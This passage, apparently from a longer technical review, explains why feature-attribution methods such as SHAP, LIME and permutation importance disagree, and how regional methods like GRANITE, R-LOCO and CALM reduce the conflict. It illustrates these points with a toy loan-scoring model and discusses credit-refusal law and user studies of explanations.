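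Two methods can disagree because they measure different quantities or credit interactions differently. SHAP explains a single prediction and splits the credit for each interaction among the features involved. SAGE also splits this credit, but it measures how features affect the model's loss. Permutation importance measures the effect on loss too, but it gives each feature full credit for its interactions, which helps explain why the two global methods rank the loan features differently.

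The framework covers LIME only partly, because LIME's kernel width is a further choice.

Two methods that answer the same question should measure the same behaviour, so any disagreement should come mainly from how they remove features and how they handle interactions between features. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) defines the disagreement problem on this basis.

### None, half or all of an interaction

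With v(S) again the estimate when the bank knows only the features in S, the three kinds of credit are:

- Pure effect: v({i}) − v(∅), the change from learning feature i first.
- Partial effect: the Shapley value, which averages over all orders.
- Full effect: v(all features) − v(all except i), the change from learning feature i last.

These are easy to compare on the loan term, which affects the score only through t × e.

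| Credit | A method that gives it | Q's loan term | All four features of Q | All four features of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Partial dependence, minus the average | 0 | 0.92 | 2.92 |
| Partial | SHAP | +0.5 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Full | Removing one feature at a time | +1 | 2.92 | 0.92 |

Only the partial effects add up to the 1.92 points that separate each applicant from the average. The pure effects leave out the interaction, and the full effects count it twice, once for the loan term and once for the employment type. Pure and full effects are the same as Oh's standalone and in-context effects if both use marginal replacement.

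All three numbers for Q's loan term are correct, although no single step in Q's case changes the estimate by half a point. The half point is the loan term's fair share of a change that two features produce only together.

The gap grows with larger interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues use the model

F(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

where the features are independent and average zero. When all three equal 1, the pure effect of x₁ is 1. The partial effect adds half of the two-way interaction and a third of the three-way one, for a total of 1.83. The full effect adds all of both and comes to 3.

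Methods can disagree even on the sign of a feature's effect. Fumagalli and colleagues gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" to a language model trained on film reviews, and the model rated it as positive. The pure effect of the word "but" was negative, while its partial and full effects were positive because it raised the rating in combination with "bad" and "enjoyable". A data scientist would call the opposite signs contradictory, although all three effects come from the same model, sentence and way of removing words.

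### A copied feature

How a method removes a feature matters when features carry the same information. Suppose the bank stores debt in two identical columns, and a simplified model's score is the value in the first column. Q has high debt, so the score is 1, compared with an average of 0.

Marginal replacement credits only the column that the model uses, as it does with Janzing and colleagues' two equal inputs. SHAP therefore gives +1 to the first column and 0 to the second.

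Under conditional replacement, the first column the bank learns raises the estimate to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each column comes first in half the orders, so SHAP gives each ½.

| Credit | Marginal: first column | Marginal: copy | Conditional: first column | Conditional: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial (SHAP) | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Full | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With marginal replacement, the kind of credit makes no difference, because the model contains no interaction. Conditional replacement introduces an interaction between the two columns that comes entirely from the data. Together they raise the estimate by 1, which is 1 less than the sum of their separate effects.

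Strongly correlated features behave much like exact copies. Fumagalli and colleagues simulated four features, one of which had no effect on the outcome, and gave every pair a correlation of 0.9. With conditional replacement, the useless feature had as large a pure effect as the others, and all four full effects were small.

Marginal replacement again describes the model, while conditional replacement describes the data. The ½ from conditional replacement would therefore mislead a bank that wanted to know whether deleting the second column would break its model.

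### Which disagreements are errors?

Using more samples can help show whether two explanations disagree because of sampling noise or because the methods calculate different things. Noise shrinks as the number of samples grows, so if it caused the disagreement, the explanations will converge. The difference between 1 and ½ for the first debt column would remain even with unlimited data and computing power, because the two methods calculate different things.

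By this test, noise can explain little of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues found, because they ran each sampling method until its results settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. Noise is still a problem for someone who compares two single runs of LIME.

Poor local fit needs a separate check because more samples don't fix it. For Q at the default kernel width, LIME's linear model accounts for only 41% of the variance in the score among the altered copies. It gives the loan term +0.17, although switching Q from a short loan to a long one adds 2 points. The 0.17 is the correct coefficient for the best-fitting linear formula, but it misstates the loan term's effect for Q, and the low fit is a warning of this. Attributions can also change while the fit stays almost constant, as LIME's did in the study of bins.

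Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms a person prefers. They are right when nobody has said what the explanation is for. But if the bank asks which column its model reads, ½ is the wrong answer, even if it was calculated carefully.

It would be convenient if a test of faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the model, could pick the winner. But these tests conflict too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine three common ones:

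- Infidelity alters the input and measures how far the attributions are from predicting the change in the output.
- Sufficiency keeps only the features that the explanation selects and checks whether the output holds up.
- Comprehensiveness removes those features and checks whether the output falls.

They show that any two of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, for example, conflict for the applicant who scores 5.5 if the explanation of the refusal is "past bankruptcy". Keeping only the bankruptcy still guarantees a refusal, so the explanation gets a perfect result for sufficiency. Removing the bankruptcy leaves high debt and t × e = +1, which also guarantee a refusal, so the explanation gets the worst possible result for comprehensiveness.

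Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement because whoever runs the test must still decide what the explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs bear on that claim and how to combine the results. They distinguish these decisions from measurement errors, much as the extra-computation test does for explanations.

### The case for one answer

Conflicting explanations may not help a person who has to act on one. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, put the user's question as "Which explanation should I believe?" A developer can study several answers, but an American lender that refuses an applicant has to state its principal reasons, and can't say that the loan term counted for either nothing, half a point or a whole point.

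*XALIGN* (2026) takes the opposite view, that disagreement gives insight into the model. It can do so for a trained analyst, since three different values for the loan term are a sure sign of an interaction. Other users may learn nothing from it. In a related experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) showed people an AI adviser's separate outputs from a vehicle's photograph and from its specifications. Conflict between the two outputs helped indicate when the adviser was wrong, but showing it did not change people's decisions, possibly in part because the interface didn't explain what a conflict meant.

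Averaging explanations reduces noise across repeated runs of one method, but averaging across methods that define importance differently produces a number with no useful interpretation. For the copied column, averaging marginal and conditional SHAP gives ¾ and ¼, which describes neither which column the model uses nor how the columns share the information.

A better way is to merge the features that cause the conflict. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* (Laberge and Ahmad, 2026) proves that interactions between groups of features cause the disagreements among explanation methods and among faithfulness tests. Without such interactions, a single explanation does best on every faithfulness test. If the bank treats loan term and employment type as one feature, that feature gets +1 for Q and −1 for P, whether the credit is pure, partial or full. Merging the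 two debt columns gives +1 under either kind of replacement.

The merged answer is less detailed, and if most features in a model interact, the groups could become too large to be useful. It also doesn't help a lender that has to list its reasons one feature at a time. That lender can rule out noise, and can rule out conditional replacement if it wants to describe its own model, but it must still decide how to split the +1 between Q's loan term and employment type, because the formula doesn't determine the split.

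## Does explaining one region of the data at a time remove the conflict?

If the bank explains self-employed applicants separately from salaried ones, it no longer has to split the +1. Every self-employed applicant has e = +1, so the formula for that group is

score = −0.5 + d + 4b + t

and it contains no interaction. For salaried applicants the last term is −t.

A region is a part of the data defined by the values of one or more features, such as "self-employed" or "self-employed with medium or high debt". A regional explanation applies an ordinary explanation method within the region and takes replacement values only from cases in it. Its scope is between that of a global explanation, which covers all cases as one region, and a local explanation, which covers a single case.

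| Loan term | Average score, all applicants | Self-employed | Salaried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −0.42 | −1.42 | +0.58 |
| Long | −0.42 | +0.58 | −1.42 |

The flat partial dependence curve for loan term turns out to be the average of two steep ones. The global scores also come closer together. They are the same in both regions:

| Measure | Debt | Past bankruptcy | Loan term | Employment type |
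|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, all applicants (points of accuracy) | 21.8 | 2.6 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Permutation, inside either region | 21.8 | 2.6 | 32.7 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, all applicants (score) | 0.667 | 0.157 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, inside either region | 0.667 | 0.157 | 1 | 0 |

Inside a region, both measures rank loan term first, debt second and bankruptcy third. Q's loan term gets +1 and P's gets −1, whether a method gives pure, partial or full credit.

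But bankruptcy still ranks below debt and loan term, although it is the reason the bank refuses P, because bankruptcies are as rare inside each region as outside it. Employment type now scores zero because it defines the regions, although it determines whether a long loan counts for or against an applicant. The bank could just as well have split the data by loan term, and then employment type would get Q's whole +1 and loan term would get zero. Splitting the data avoids the arbitrary equal division of credit between the two features, but which one gets all the credit then depends on an arbitrary choice of split.

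A badly chosen region can hide the reason for a decision. Among applicants with a past bankruptcy, the average score is 3.5, so P is 2 points below average. P's SHAP values in that region are −1 for debt, −0.5 each for loan term and employment type, and 0 for bankruptcy. These values correctly explain why P looks safer than other applicants with a past bankruptcy, but not why the bank refuses P. A reader therefore needs the region's conditions and average score as well as the attributions.

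### How GRANITE chooses regions

The employment split was easy to find because the formula is short. For other models, Herbinger and colleagues use GRANITE to search for regions where two explanations of the same behaviour agree. In a region Ω, the disagreement between the two is

R(Ω) = E[ Σᵢ ℓ(φ₁(i) − φ₂(i)) ]

where φ₁(i) and φ₂(i) are the two methods' values for feature i, and ℓ is a penalty such as the square. For local explanations, the expectation averages over the cases in the region.

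When two methods replace features in the same way, Herbinger and colleagues prove that the gap between them consists entirely of interactions:

φ₁(i) − φ₂(i) = Σ_S [w₁(S) − w₂(S)] × Δ(S)

The sum runs over every set S that contains feature i and at least one other feature. Δ(S) is the joint effect of the features in S beyond the effects of all smaller sets. The weight w(S) is 0 for pure credit, 1/|S| for partial credit and 1 for full credit. For Q's loan term, the only nonzero Δ is the +1 it shares with employment type, so the sum is 0, ½ and 1 respectively. Among self-employed applicants Δ is zero, so the choice of weight makes no difference.

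When the methods differ in marginal and conditional replacement instead, the gap comes from

δ(x, S) = E[ (w − 1) × f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Here w is the probability of the replacement values among cases that match x on S, divided by their probability in the region as a whole. If the features are independent inside the region, w is always 1 and the gap disappears.

The paper's example is the model 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, in which x₃ is −1 or +1 with equal chance and x₄ has mean x₃ and variance 1. When x₃ and x₄ are both 1, the pure effect of x₄ is 2 under marginal replacement but 2.76 under conditional replacement, because a high x₄ makes x₃ = +1 more likely. Inside the region x₃ = 1, both methods give 0. They agree because x₃ is fixed there, so x₄ carries no information about it. The effect is 0 because it is now measured from the region's average x₄, which is 1, although the model depends on x₄ as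 much as before.

GRANITE finds its regions by growing a decision tree:

1. Take a sample of cases and run the model on every pairing of them, with one feature from one case and the rest from another. Store the outputs.
2. Try splitting the sample in two at a series of cut-offs on each feature.
3. For each possible split, use the stored outputs to recompute both explanations on each side and measure the remaining disagreement.
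4. Keep the best split and repeat the search inside each part. Stop at a set depth, or when a part is too small to divide into groups of at least 20 cases.
5. Undo any split that reduces the disagreement too little to justify an extra region.

On the loan score, the squared disagreement between pure and full effects averages 2 per applicant, with 1 from loan term and 1 from employment type. Splitting the data by debt or bankruptcy leaves the disagreement at 2 in every region, while splitting by employment type or loan term removes it.

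The decision takes more work, because the threshold makes the other features interact too:

| Regions | Disagreement about the decision | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants together | 0.387 | 100% |
| Split by employment type | 0.117 | 30% |
| Split by employment type and loan term | 0.004 | 1% |

In all four final regions, the bank refuses anyone with a bankruptcy. It also refuses anyone with at least middling debt, but only where t × e = +1. Loan term and employment type, which led the permutation ranking, now score zero in every region.

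The bank could keep splitting the data until each region contained only refusals or only approvals. Every method would then agree that no feature matters within any region, and the list of regions would be the whole explanation, much like the clauses of a Tsetlin machine. Regional attributions can therefore show little disagreement without being informative.

### GRANITE on real data

Herbinger and colleagues' main test used hourly bicycle rentals from 2011 and 2012. They chose regions on the training data and measured disagreement on separate test data. These are the results for gradient-boosted trees, as percentages of the disagreement without regions:

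| Explanations compared | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE curves and partial dependence | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Full and pure importance for the model's loss | 42 | 16 | 6 |
| Conditional and marginal average curves | 36 | 16 | 11 |
| Conditional and marginal permutation importance | 26 | 6 | 3 |

Results for a neural network and a random forest were similar. The regions also made sense, since predicted rentals peaked at commuting times on working days and in the afternoon on days off.

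One feature records whether the day is a working day. Ordinary permutation importance ranked it second, but the conditional version gave it no importance, because the weekday and the holiday calendar determine it exactly. Once the data were split by hour and working day, both methods gave it zero importance. Herbinger and colleagues caution that the feature still matters, because it changes how the model behaves from one region to another.

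GRANITE was also applied to a simulated robot arm and to diabetes progression. In all three tasks the model predicts a quantity, so the results don't show how well the method works with a classifier's threshold.

Several earlier methods are special cases of GRANITE. REPID, from 2022, splits the data so that one feature's ICE curves have similar shapes within each region, and later methods do the same for several features at once. GRANITE can also work on groups of features, or keep pairwise interactions and remove only interactions among three or more features. For the robot arm, removing every interaction took eight regions, while keeping the pairwise ones took four.

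### R-LOCO, step by step

Amoukou and Brunel choose regions in a different way, because they want to avoid crediting features that are inactive near a case, as SHAP and LIME can do. Their method, R-LOCO, groups cases by which features the prediction needs:

1. Train one model on all the features, and another without each feature in turn.
2. For every case, record how much worse the prediction gets without feature j. With squared error, this is Δⱼ = (y − f₋ⱼ(x))² − (y − f(x))².
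3. Describe each case by its list of changes, (Δ₁, …, Δₚ), and cluster cases with similar lists.
4. Turn the clusters into regions by assigning any new case to the cluster whose members have the most similar feature values.
5. Report the average Δⱼ in the cluster as the importance of feature j for every case in it.

As printed, step 4 compares total distances to the members of each cluster without dividing by the number of members. This would assign many cases to a small cluster even when they are much closer to a large one, so Amoukou and Brunel presumably intended an average.

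With the loan score as both the label and the full model's output, P and Q have these lists:

| Applicant | Debt | Past bankruptcy | Loan term | Employment type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 15.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 0.006 | 1 | 1 |

The clustering would almost certainly put bankrupt applicants in their own group and rank bankruptcy first for them. R-LOCO would therefore handle this rare feature, which the employment split ranked near the bottom. But every applicant has a 1 for both loan term and employment type, so the clusters can't show that a long loan helps some applicants and hurts others.

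Amoukou and Brunel recognise this weakness in a model of the same form, x₂ × sgn(x₁), where sgn is −1 for a negative number and +1 otherwise. They suggest adding the signed difference f − f₋ⱼ to each case's list and say that this separates negative from positive x₁, but it doesn't if x₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative. A case with x₁ below 0 and x₂ = 0.5 has the same list as one with x₁ above 0 and x₂ = −0.5. In the loan model, the signed difference is t × e, so self-employed applicants with long loans would share a group with salaried applicants with short ones. That group would have a clear direction but would mix the two types of employment.

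### R-LOCO against SHAP and LIME

Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on three artificial models with independent features. The first is the piecewise linear model described earlier, the second adds squares and square roots, and the third uses products of features with two separate switches. The table gives the percentage of locally active features that each method found.

| Method | Piecewise linear | With curves | With interactions |
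|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97 | 86 | 67 |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| R-LOCO, clustering on feature values | 89 | 74 | 65 |
| LOCO, without regions | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| LIME | 53 | 43 | 44 |
| SHAP | 41 | 30 | 44 |

Most of R-LOCO's errors came from its clusters, since it was nearly perfect when it had the true regions. Clustering on the loss changes worked better than clustering on the feature values, though only slightly in the third model. The SHAP figures probably understate how well exact SHAP values would do.

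Using real data on diabetes and California house prices, the researchers set the top-ranked features to zero and measured how much the prediction error changed. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On house prices, it did best for the top three features, while an earlier regional method by Laberge and colleagues was slightly better for the rest. The test favours R-LOCO because R-LOCO's scores also measure prediction error.

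R-LOCO is very fast once trained. On the house-price data, explaining the test cases took 0.03 seconds, compared with 20.7 for SHAP and 34.7 for LIME. But training took 33.5 seconds, so R-LOCO saves time only when a user has many cases to explain. It also doesn't need to query the original model, because it can fit its own models to a fixed set of predictions. A bank that used it this way would be explaining those stand-in models, which may not match its classifier exactly.

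### Recomputing explanations inside each cohort

Clustering ordinary SHAP values and averaging them within each cluster is simpler, but Amoukou and Brunel found that it did no better than plain SHAP. The values already contain information from outside the cluster, and averaging doesn't remove it.

*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by recomputing the explanations as the regions, which it calls cohorts, change. The algorithm starts from a few randomly chosen cases and assigns every other case to the nearest one. It then recomputes each local explanation using only data from the same cohort, redraws the cohorts to group cases with similar explanations, and repeats both steps. Changing the boundaries changes the explanations, which can change the boundaries again, so the process may never settle. The algorithm therefore stops when several rounds bring no improvement, and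 tries again from new starting points.

In an artificial task, a model predicted disease from a patient's age and family history. LIME gave age more weight for almost every patient. Only CohEx found a cohort in which family history mattered more.

To test whether a cohort's explanation depended on data outside the cohort, Meng and colleagues randomly changed the model's outputs for that outside data and measured how much the explanation changed. For bicycle rentals, the average squared change was 0.50, compared with 2.5 to 3.6 for three other methods. Part of this advantage may be automatic. If the SHAP values were averaged with their signs, recomputing them against the cohort's own average would always keep the result close to zero, so it could hardly change.

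The cohorts were much less stable. When the researchers repeated the rental analysis, the agreement between runs was 44%, where 100% means identical cohorts. REPID, which grows a tree, scored 100%.

### Regions and sets of good models

Even inside a stable region, several models may predict almost equally well while using different features. Li, Barnard and Deng (2026) warn in *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* that explaining only one of them can mislead. They propose sampling a few models with diverse attributions from the "Rashomon set", the set of all models whose loss is close to the best.

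*Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) measures the problem by finding the feature that the largest share of near-optimal models place in their top k, then subtracting that share from 1. A score of 0 means all these models have at least one top-k feature in common. The higher the score, the easier it is to choose a good model that supports a preferred claim about which features matter.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) introduced model class reliance, which reports the lowest and highest importance a feature has across all the models that perform well. *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models* (Tohidian, Hill and colleagues, 2026) calculates this range in a neighbourhood around one case, where the model or the data behave consistently. The method found local patterns in artificial and real data that global methods missed.

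The neighbourhood affects how much linear models of the loan score rely on loan term. Suppose a linear model counts as good if its mean squared error is within 0.1 of the best linear model's, and its reliance on loan term is how much shuffling that column increases this error. Among all applicants, every linear model has a reliance of 0, because the score has no overall upward or downward trend with loan term. Among self-employed applicants, the good models' reliance ranges from 1.37 to 2.63, so every good linear model for that group uses loan term.

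This range describes what good models have in common, not what the bank's one model did.

### Models that are additive within regions

A bank could also build the regions into the classifier. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* describes the conditionally additive local model, or CALM. CALM is an additive model in which a feature can have several curves, and the values of other features determine which one applies. In a model of bicycle rentals, 8 a.m. adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

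Training begins with an accurate black-box model. For each feature that seems to interact with others, the algorithm looks for splits that make that feature's ICE curves more alike. It keeps the splits that best help an additive model reproduce the black box, then fits the final curves to the data. Each feature has its own regions, so a feature that doesn't interact keeps a single curve.

For the loan score, CALM could give loan term a rising curve for the self-employed and a falling curve for the salaried. Employment type would then have a flat curve, even though changing it switches the applicant to the other loan-term curve and moves the score up or down by 2 points. CALM's plots mark such "hidden jumps" with a dotted line that shows how large the jump could be. The reader needs the other feature's plot to work out the exact size for one applicant.

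Across 10 classification datasets, CALM was more accurate than an explainable boosting machine without pair terms on three and about as accurate on the other seven. With pair terms, the boosting machine was more accurate than CALM on three datasets and about as accurate on the other seven. CALM needed about eight extra curves on average, while the boosting machine used about 15 pair plots. In a study, 25 people answered 54% of questions correctly using CALM's curves and 34% using curves with heat maps. The researchers didn't vary the order of the two formats, so practice may account for some of the difference.

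| Method | How it chooses regions | What it reports in each |
|---|---|---|
| GRANITE | Two explanation methods agree | Either method's explanation |
| R-LOCO | Leaving out features has similar effects on the loss | Average loss change per feature |
| CohEx | Recomputed local explanations are similar | Their average |
| Local model class reliance | Behaviour is stable around one case | Range of importance across good models |
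| CALM | A feature's effect has a consistent shape | A curve that is part of the model |

### What regions cost

Every split leaves fewer cases in each region. A sample of 1,000 loan applicants contains about 20 with a bankruptcy, just enough for one GRANITE region, and dividing them by employment would leave about 10 in each group. Estimates from such small groups are unreliable, as they were for the groups of five road accidents in Addis Ababa.

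Refitting the model can also change the boundaries. The CALM researchers trained each model on five overlapping samples. For 71% of features, all five versions used the same features to define the regions. When a split recurred, its cut-off typically varied by 0.08 standard deviations. A band that wide in the middle of a bell-shaped distribution contains about 3% of cases, which could change region after retraining.

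More regions also mean more curves to read. For the robot arm, GRANITE's eight regions turned eight curves into 64. Two curves for loan term are easier to follow than 12 crossing ICE curves, but 64 curves may be harder to use than the original conflicting explanations.

The result also depends on which disagreement the analyst wants to reduce. On the rental data, GRANITE split by working day and hour to reduce interactions, but by hour and temperature to bring the marginal and conditional curves closer together. For the loan model, one split is enough to remove the conflict for the score but not for the decision. An analyst who reports regions should therefore name the output being explained and the two methods the regions are meant to reconcile.

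### Cases near a boundary

Employment type has only two values, so no applicant is close to the boundary between the two loan regions. Continuous features are harder because their values can fall close to a boundary. Suppose a model's output is u × v, where u and v are independent features spread evenly between −1 and +1. Splitting at v = 0 removes 75% of the squared disagreement between pure and full effects. The regional curve for u then has a slope of +0.5 where v is positive and −0.5 where v is negative.

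A case with v = 0.01 therefore gets a clearly positive effect for u, and a case with v = −0.01 gets a clearly negative one, although u has almost no effect on either in the model. Using four equal regions removes 94% of the disagreement, but the slopes on either side of zero are still +0.25 and −0.25. Explanations can be wrong for cases near the edge of a region even when the average disagreement is low.

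R-LOCO sets aside cases that are equally close to two clusters as "undecidable". With continuous features, exact ties almost never happen, so a case that is only slightly closer to one cluster gets that cluster's explanation without any warning. Misplaced cases also distort the explanation for the other cases in that cluster. In the earlier model, whose output is 4u when v is positive and 0 otherwise, u should have no importance when v is negative. If u is always −1 or +1 and v is actually positive for 10% of the cases in the negative cluster, R-LOCO gives u an importance of 1.6 in that cluster instead of 0.

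Averaging the explanations from both sides would work for u × v, where the average of +0.5 and −0.5 is close to the true slope. It would fail for the model that switches at v = 0, where the average is 2 but the slope is 4 on one side and 0 on the other. An analyst can tell the two situations apart by running the model on copies of the case just inside and just outside the boundary. GRANITE, R-LOCO and CohEx don't include this check or a rule for how close to a boundary a case must be to need it.

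## Which explanation does a refused applicant, an auditor or a developer need?

Whether to explain the whole model, one region or one case depends on what the reader wants to do with the explanation, and an explanation that helps one reader can mislead another. For example, a refused applicant may want to know why the bank refused the loan, an auditor whether the model treats some applicants differently from others, and a developer whether the model can do without one of its features.

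| User | Account that answers the question | Account that misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant P | P's local attribution, with past bankruptcy at +3.92 | The permutation ranking, with loan term and employment type first |
| Auditor | Refusal rates by feature value and group | One applicant's attributions |
| Developer | A retrained model, with a count of whose decisions change | The permutation ranking, with bankruptcy last |

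If the bank sent every refused applicant the top two features of its permutation ranking, P's letter would list loan term and employment type but leave out the bankruptcy. P might then apply again for a short loan, but because P is salaried, that would raise the score from 1.5 to 3.5. The same letter would be partly right for Q, whose loan term and employment type counted toward refusal, but it would leave out Q's debt, which counted more than either.

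### What the law requires

Three legal rules on reasons for refusing credit all require an explanation of the individual decision, and none requires a global ranking of features.

| Rule | Account it calls for | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B, 12 CFR 1002.9 | Local: the principal reasons for this refusal | In force, but without the regulator's guidance on complex algorithms |
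| EU data protection law, as interpreted in case C-203/22 | Local, possibly in what-if form | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Local, plus the AI system's role in the decision | Formally applicable, but probably without effect on credit models until 2 December 2027 |

Regulation B requires a lender to give specific reasons for a refusal, including the principal ones. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so it would not be enough to tell P that 1.5 is above the threshold. The regulation's official text, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), includes an example like P's case, in which a lender tells someone it would not approve a mortgage because of a bankruptcy on their record. That lender has refused an application, so the notice requirements apply.

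The CFPB's official interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with a baseline of either the average for all applicants or the average for applicants who only just passed. In the loan model, the applicants who only just pass score −0.5. Their average debt is middling, none has a bankruptcy, and t × e averages zero. Against this second baseline, P's bankruptcy contributes +4 instead of +3.92, and Q's clean record contributes 0 instead of −0.08. Both baselines therefore give the same main reasons, but neither determines how to divide the interaction between Q's loan term and employment type.

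In May 2022, CFPB (2022) announced a circular confirming that lenders owe applicants specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. In another circular, CFPB (2023) told lenders not to pick reasons from the checklist on a sample form when none of them fits the case. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. According to the withdrawal notice, quoted in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but the Bureau must not enforce or rely on the guidance during its review. Regulation B did not change, so a lender with a complex model still owes applicants specific reasons.

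The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, the case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit rating. The court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company doesn't have to publish its algorithm, but it must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied.

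The CJEU's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) also suggests that it may be enough to give the person a what-if account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the bank could tell Q that it would have approved a short loan, and P that it would have approved the application without the bankruptcy.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk AI system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The start date is less clear. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that the July 2026 amendments did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026. The adopted text from the Council of the EU (2026) does not postpone Article 86 by name, but it postpones the rules that determine which systems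 are high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. Because the right depends on that classification, applicants probably can't use it against a credit model before then.

Under the amendments, the Act will cover a high-risk system already in use on that date only if its design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline for systems that public authorities use. A private bank that already uses its classifier might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86 unless it redesigns the model.

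### Why a reason is not advice

The largest contribution to P's score comes from a feature P can't change. P already has the lowest score an applicant with a bankruptcy can get, so no change to debt, loan term or employment type would help, even in combination.

On the other hand, a feature can have a small contribution even when changing it would change the decision. An applicant with middling debt, no bankruptcy and t × e = +1 scores 0.5, and the bank refuses the loan. Debt has a SHAP value of 0 for this applicant because middling debt is average. But with low debt the applicant would score −0.5, and the bank would approve the loan.

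Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, propose measuring directly what a change would achieve. The responsiveness of feature j for applicant x is

μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approve | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) )

Here Aⱼ(x) is the set of possible changes to feature j, including their effects on other features. For example, an applicant whose credit history gets longer also gets older. If every possible change is equally likely, the score is the share of changes that lead to approval. A feature that can't change has a score of 0.

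| Feature | SHAP value for P | Responsiveness for P | SHAP value for Q | Responsiveness for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Past bankruptcy | +3.92 | 0 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Loan term | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 1 |
| Employment type | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 1 |

Q's debt has twice the SHAP value of the loan term but half the responsiveness. Low debt would get Q approved, but middling debt would leave the score at 0.5. The only possible change to the loan term is to a short loan, which would also get Q approved.

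Cheon and colleagues tested the difference on three lending datasets. For each refused applicant, they listed the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores, since American lenders usually give up to four reasons. They then checked whether changing just one of those features could reverse the refusal. With a logistic regression trained on the HELOC data, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no feature that could reverse the refusal on its own.

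These figures partly reflect the model. In that test, 22.2% of refused applicants could not have gained approval through any change, and 36.8% would have had to change at least two features. No list of single features could have helped either group. For the remaining 41.0%, SHAP's list included a useful feature in 55% of cases and LIME's in 18%. Choosing the top four only from features that people can change raised SHAP's rate to 72%. On German credit data, 74.2% of refused applicants could have reversed the decision by changing one feature, but SHAP's list never included one that would have worked.

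Even naming a responsive feature can be poor advice if the applicant doesn't know which way to change it or by how much. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. Reducing this to 66% would have led to approval, but reducing it to 55% would not. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, would have had to earn at least 581 less to get approved by changing income alone. Advising someone to earn less would be absurd, but a developer could learn from this result that the model needs repair.

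The basic responsiveness score also does not account for effort. Q's loan term and employment type both score 1, although asking for a shorter loan is much easier than changing jobs. Cheon and colleagues suggest weighting each change by its difficulty.

They also propose withholding the usual explanation from people whose refusal would stand whatever they changed, because a list of features would give them false hope. P is in this position, but under Regulation B the bank still owes P the principal reasons. Those reasons could also reveal a mistake, for example if the letter lists "past bankruptcy" and P has never been bankrupt. What-if advice should therefore accompany the local attribution, not replace it.

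### What people conclude from these displays

Applicants often read an attribution as advice on what to change, which it does not give. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. Each saw three explanations of the same person's credit score: SHAP values, ICE curves, and a counterfactual that showed the smallest change needed for a better score. All nine read the SHAP ranking correctly, but four also took the sign and size of a SHAP value to show what changing the feature would do, and three used the signs to work out what the person should change. One reasoned that negative contributions meant low values, so those values had to go up.

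All nine participants made a different mistake with the ICE curves: they used the curves' steepness or shape to rank the features' importance for the current score, which ICE curves don't measure. Seeing the three explanations side by side did not reliably correct these mistakes. Some participants ignored displays that conflicted with their first interpretation, or took apparent agreement as proof that it was right.

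Xuan and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 316 people, who saw either SHAP values or ICE curves. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw only the display, the second also had a chatbot that pointed out when the display couldn't answer a question, and the third had a chatbot that also supplied an explanation that could answer it. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The display contained the answer to four questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

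| Help before the test | SHAP: answerable questions correct | SHAP: unanswerable questions recognised | ICE: unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display alone | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplies a suitable explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

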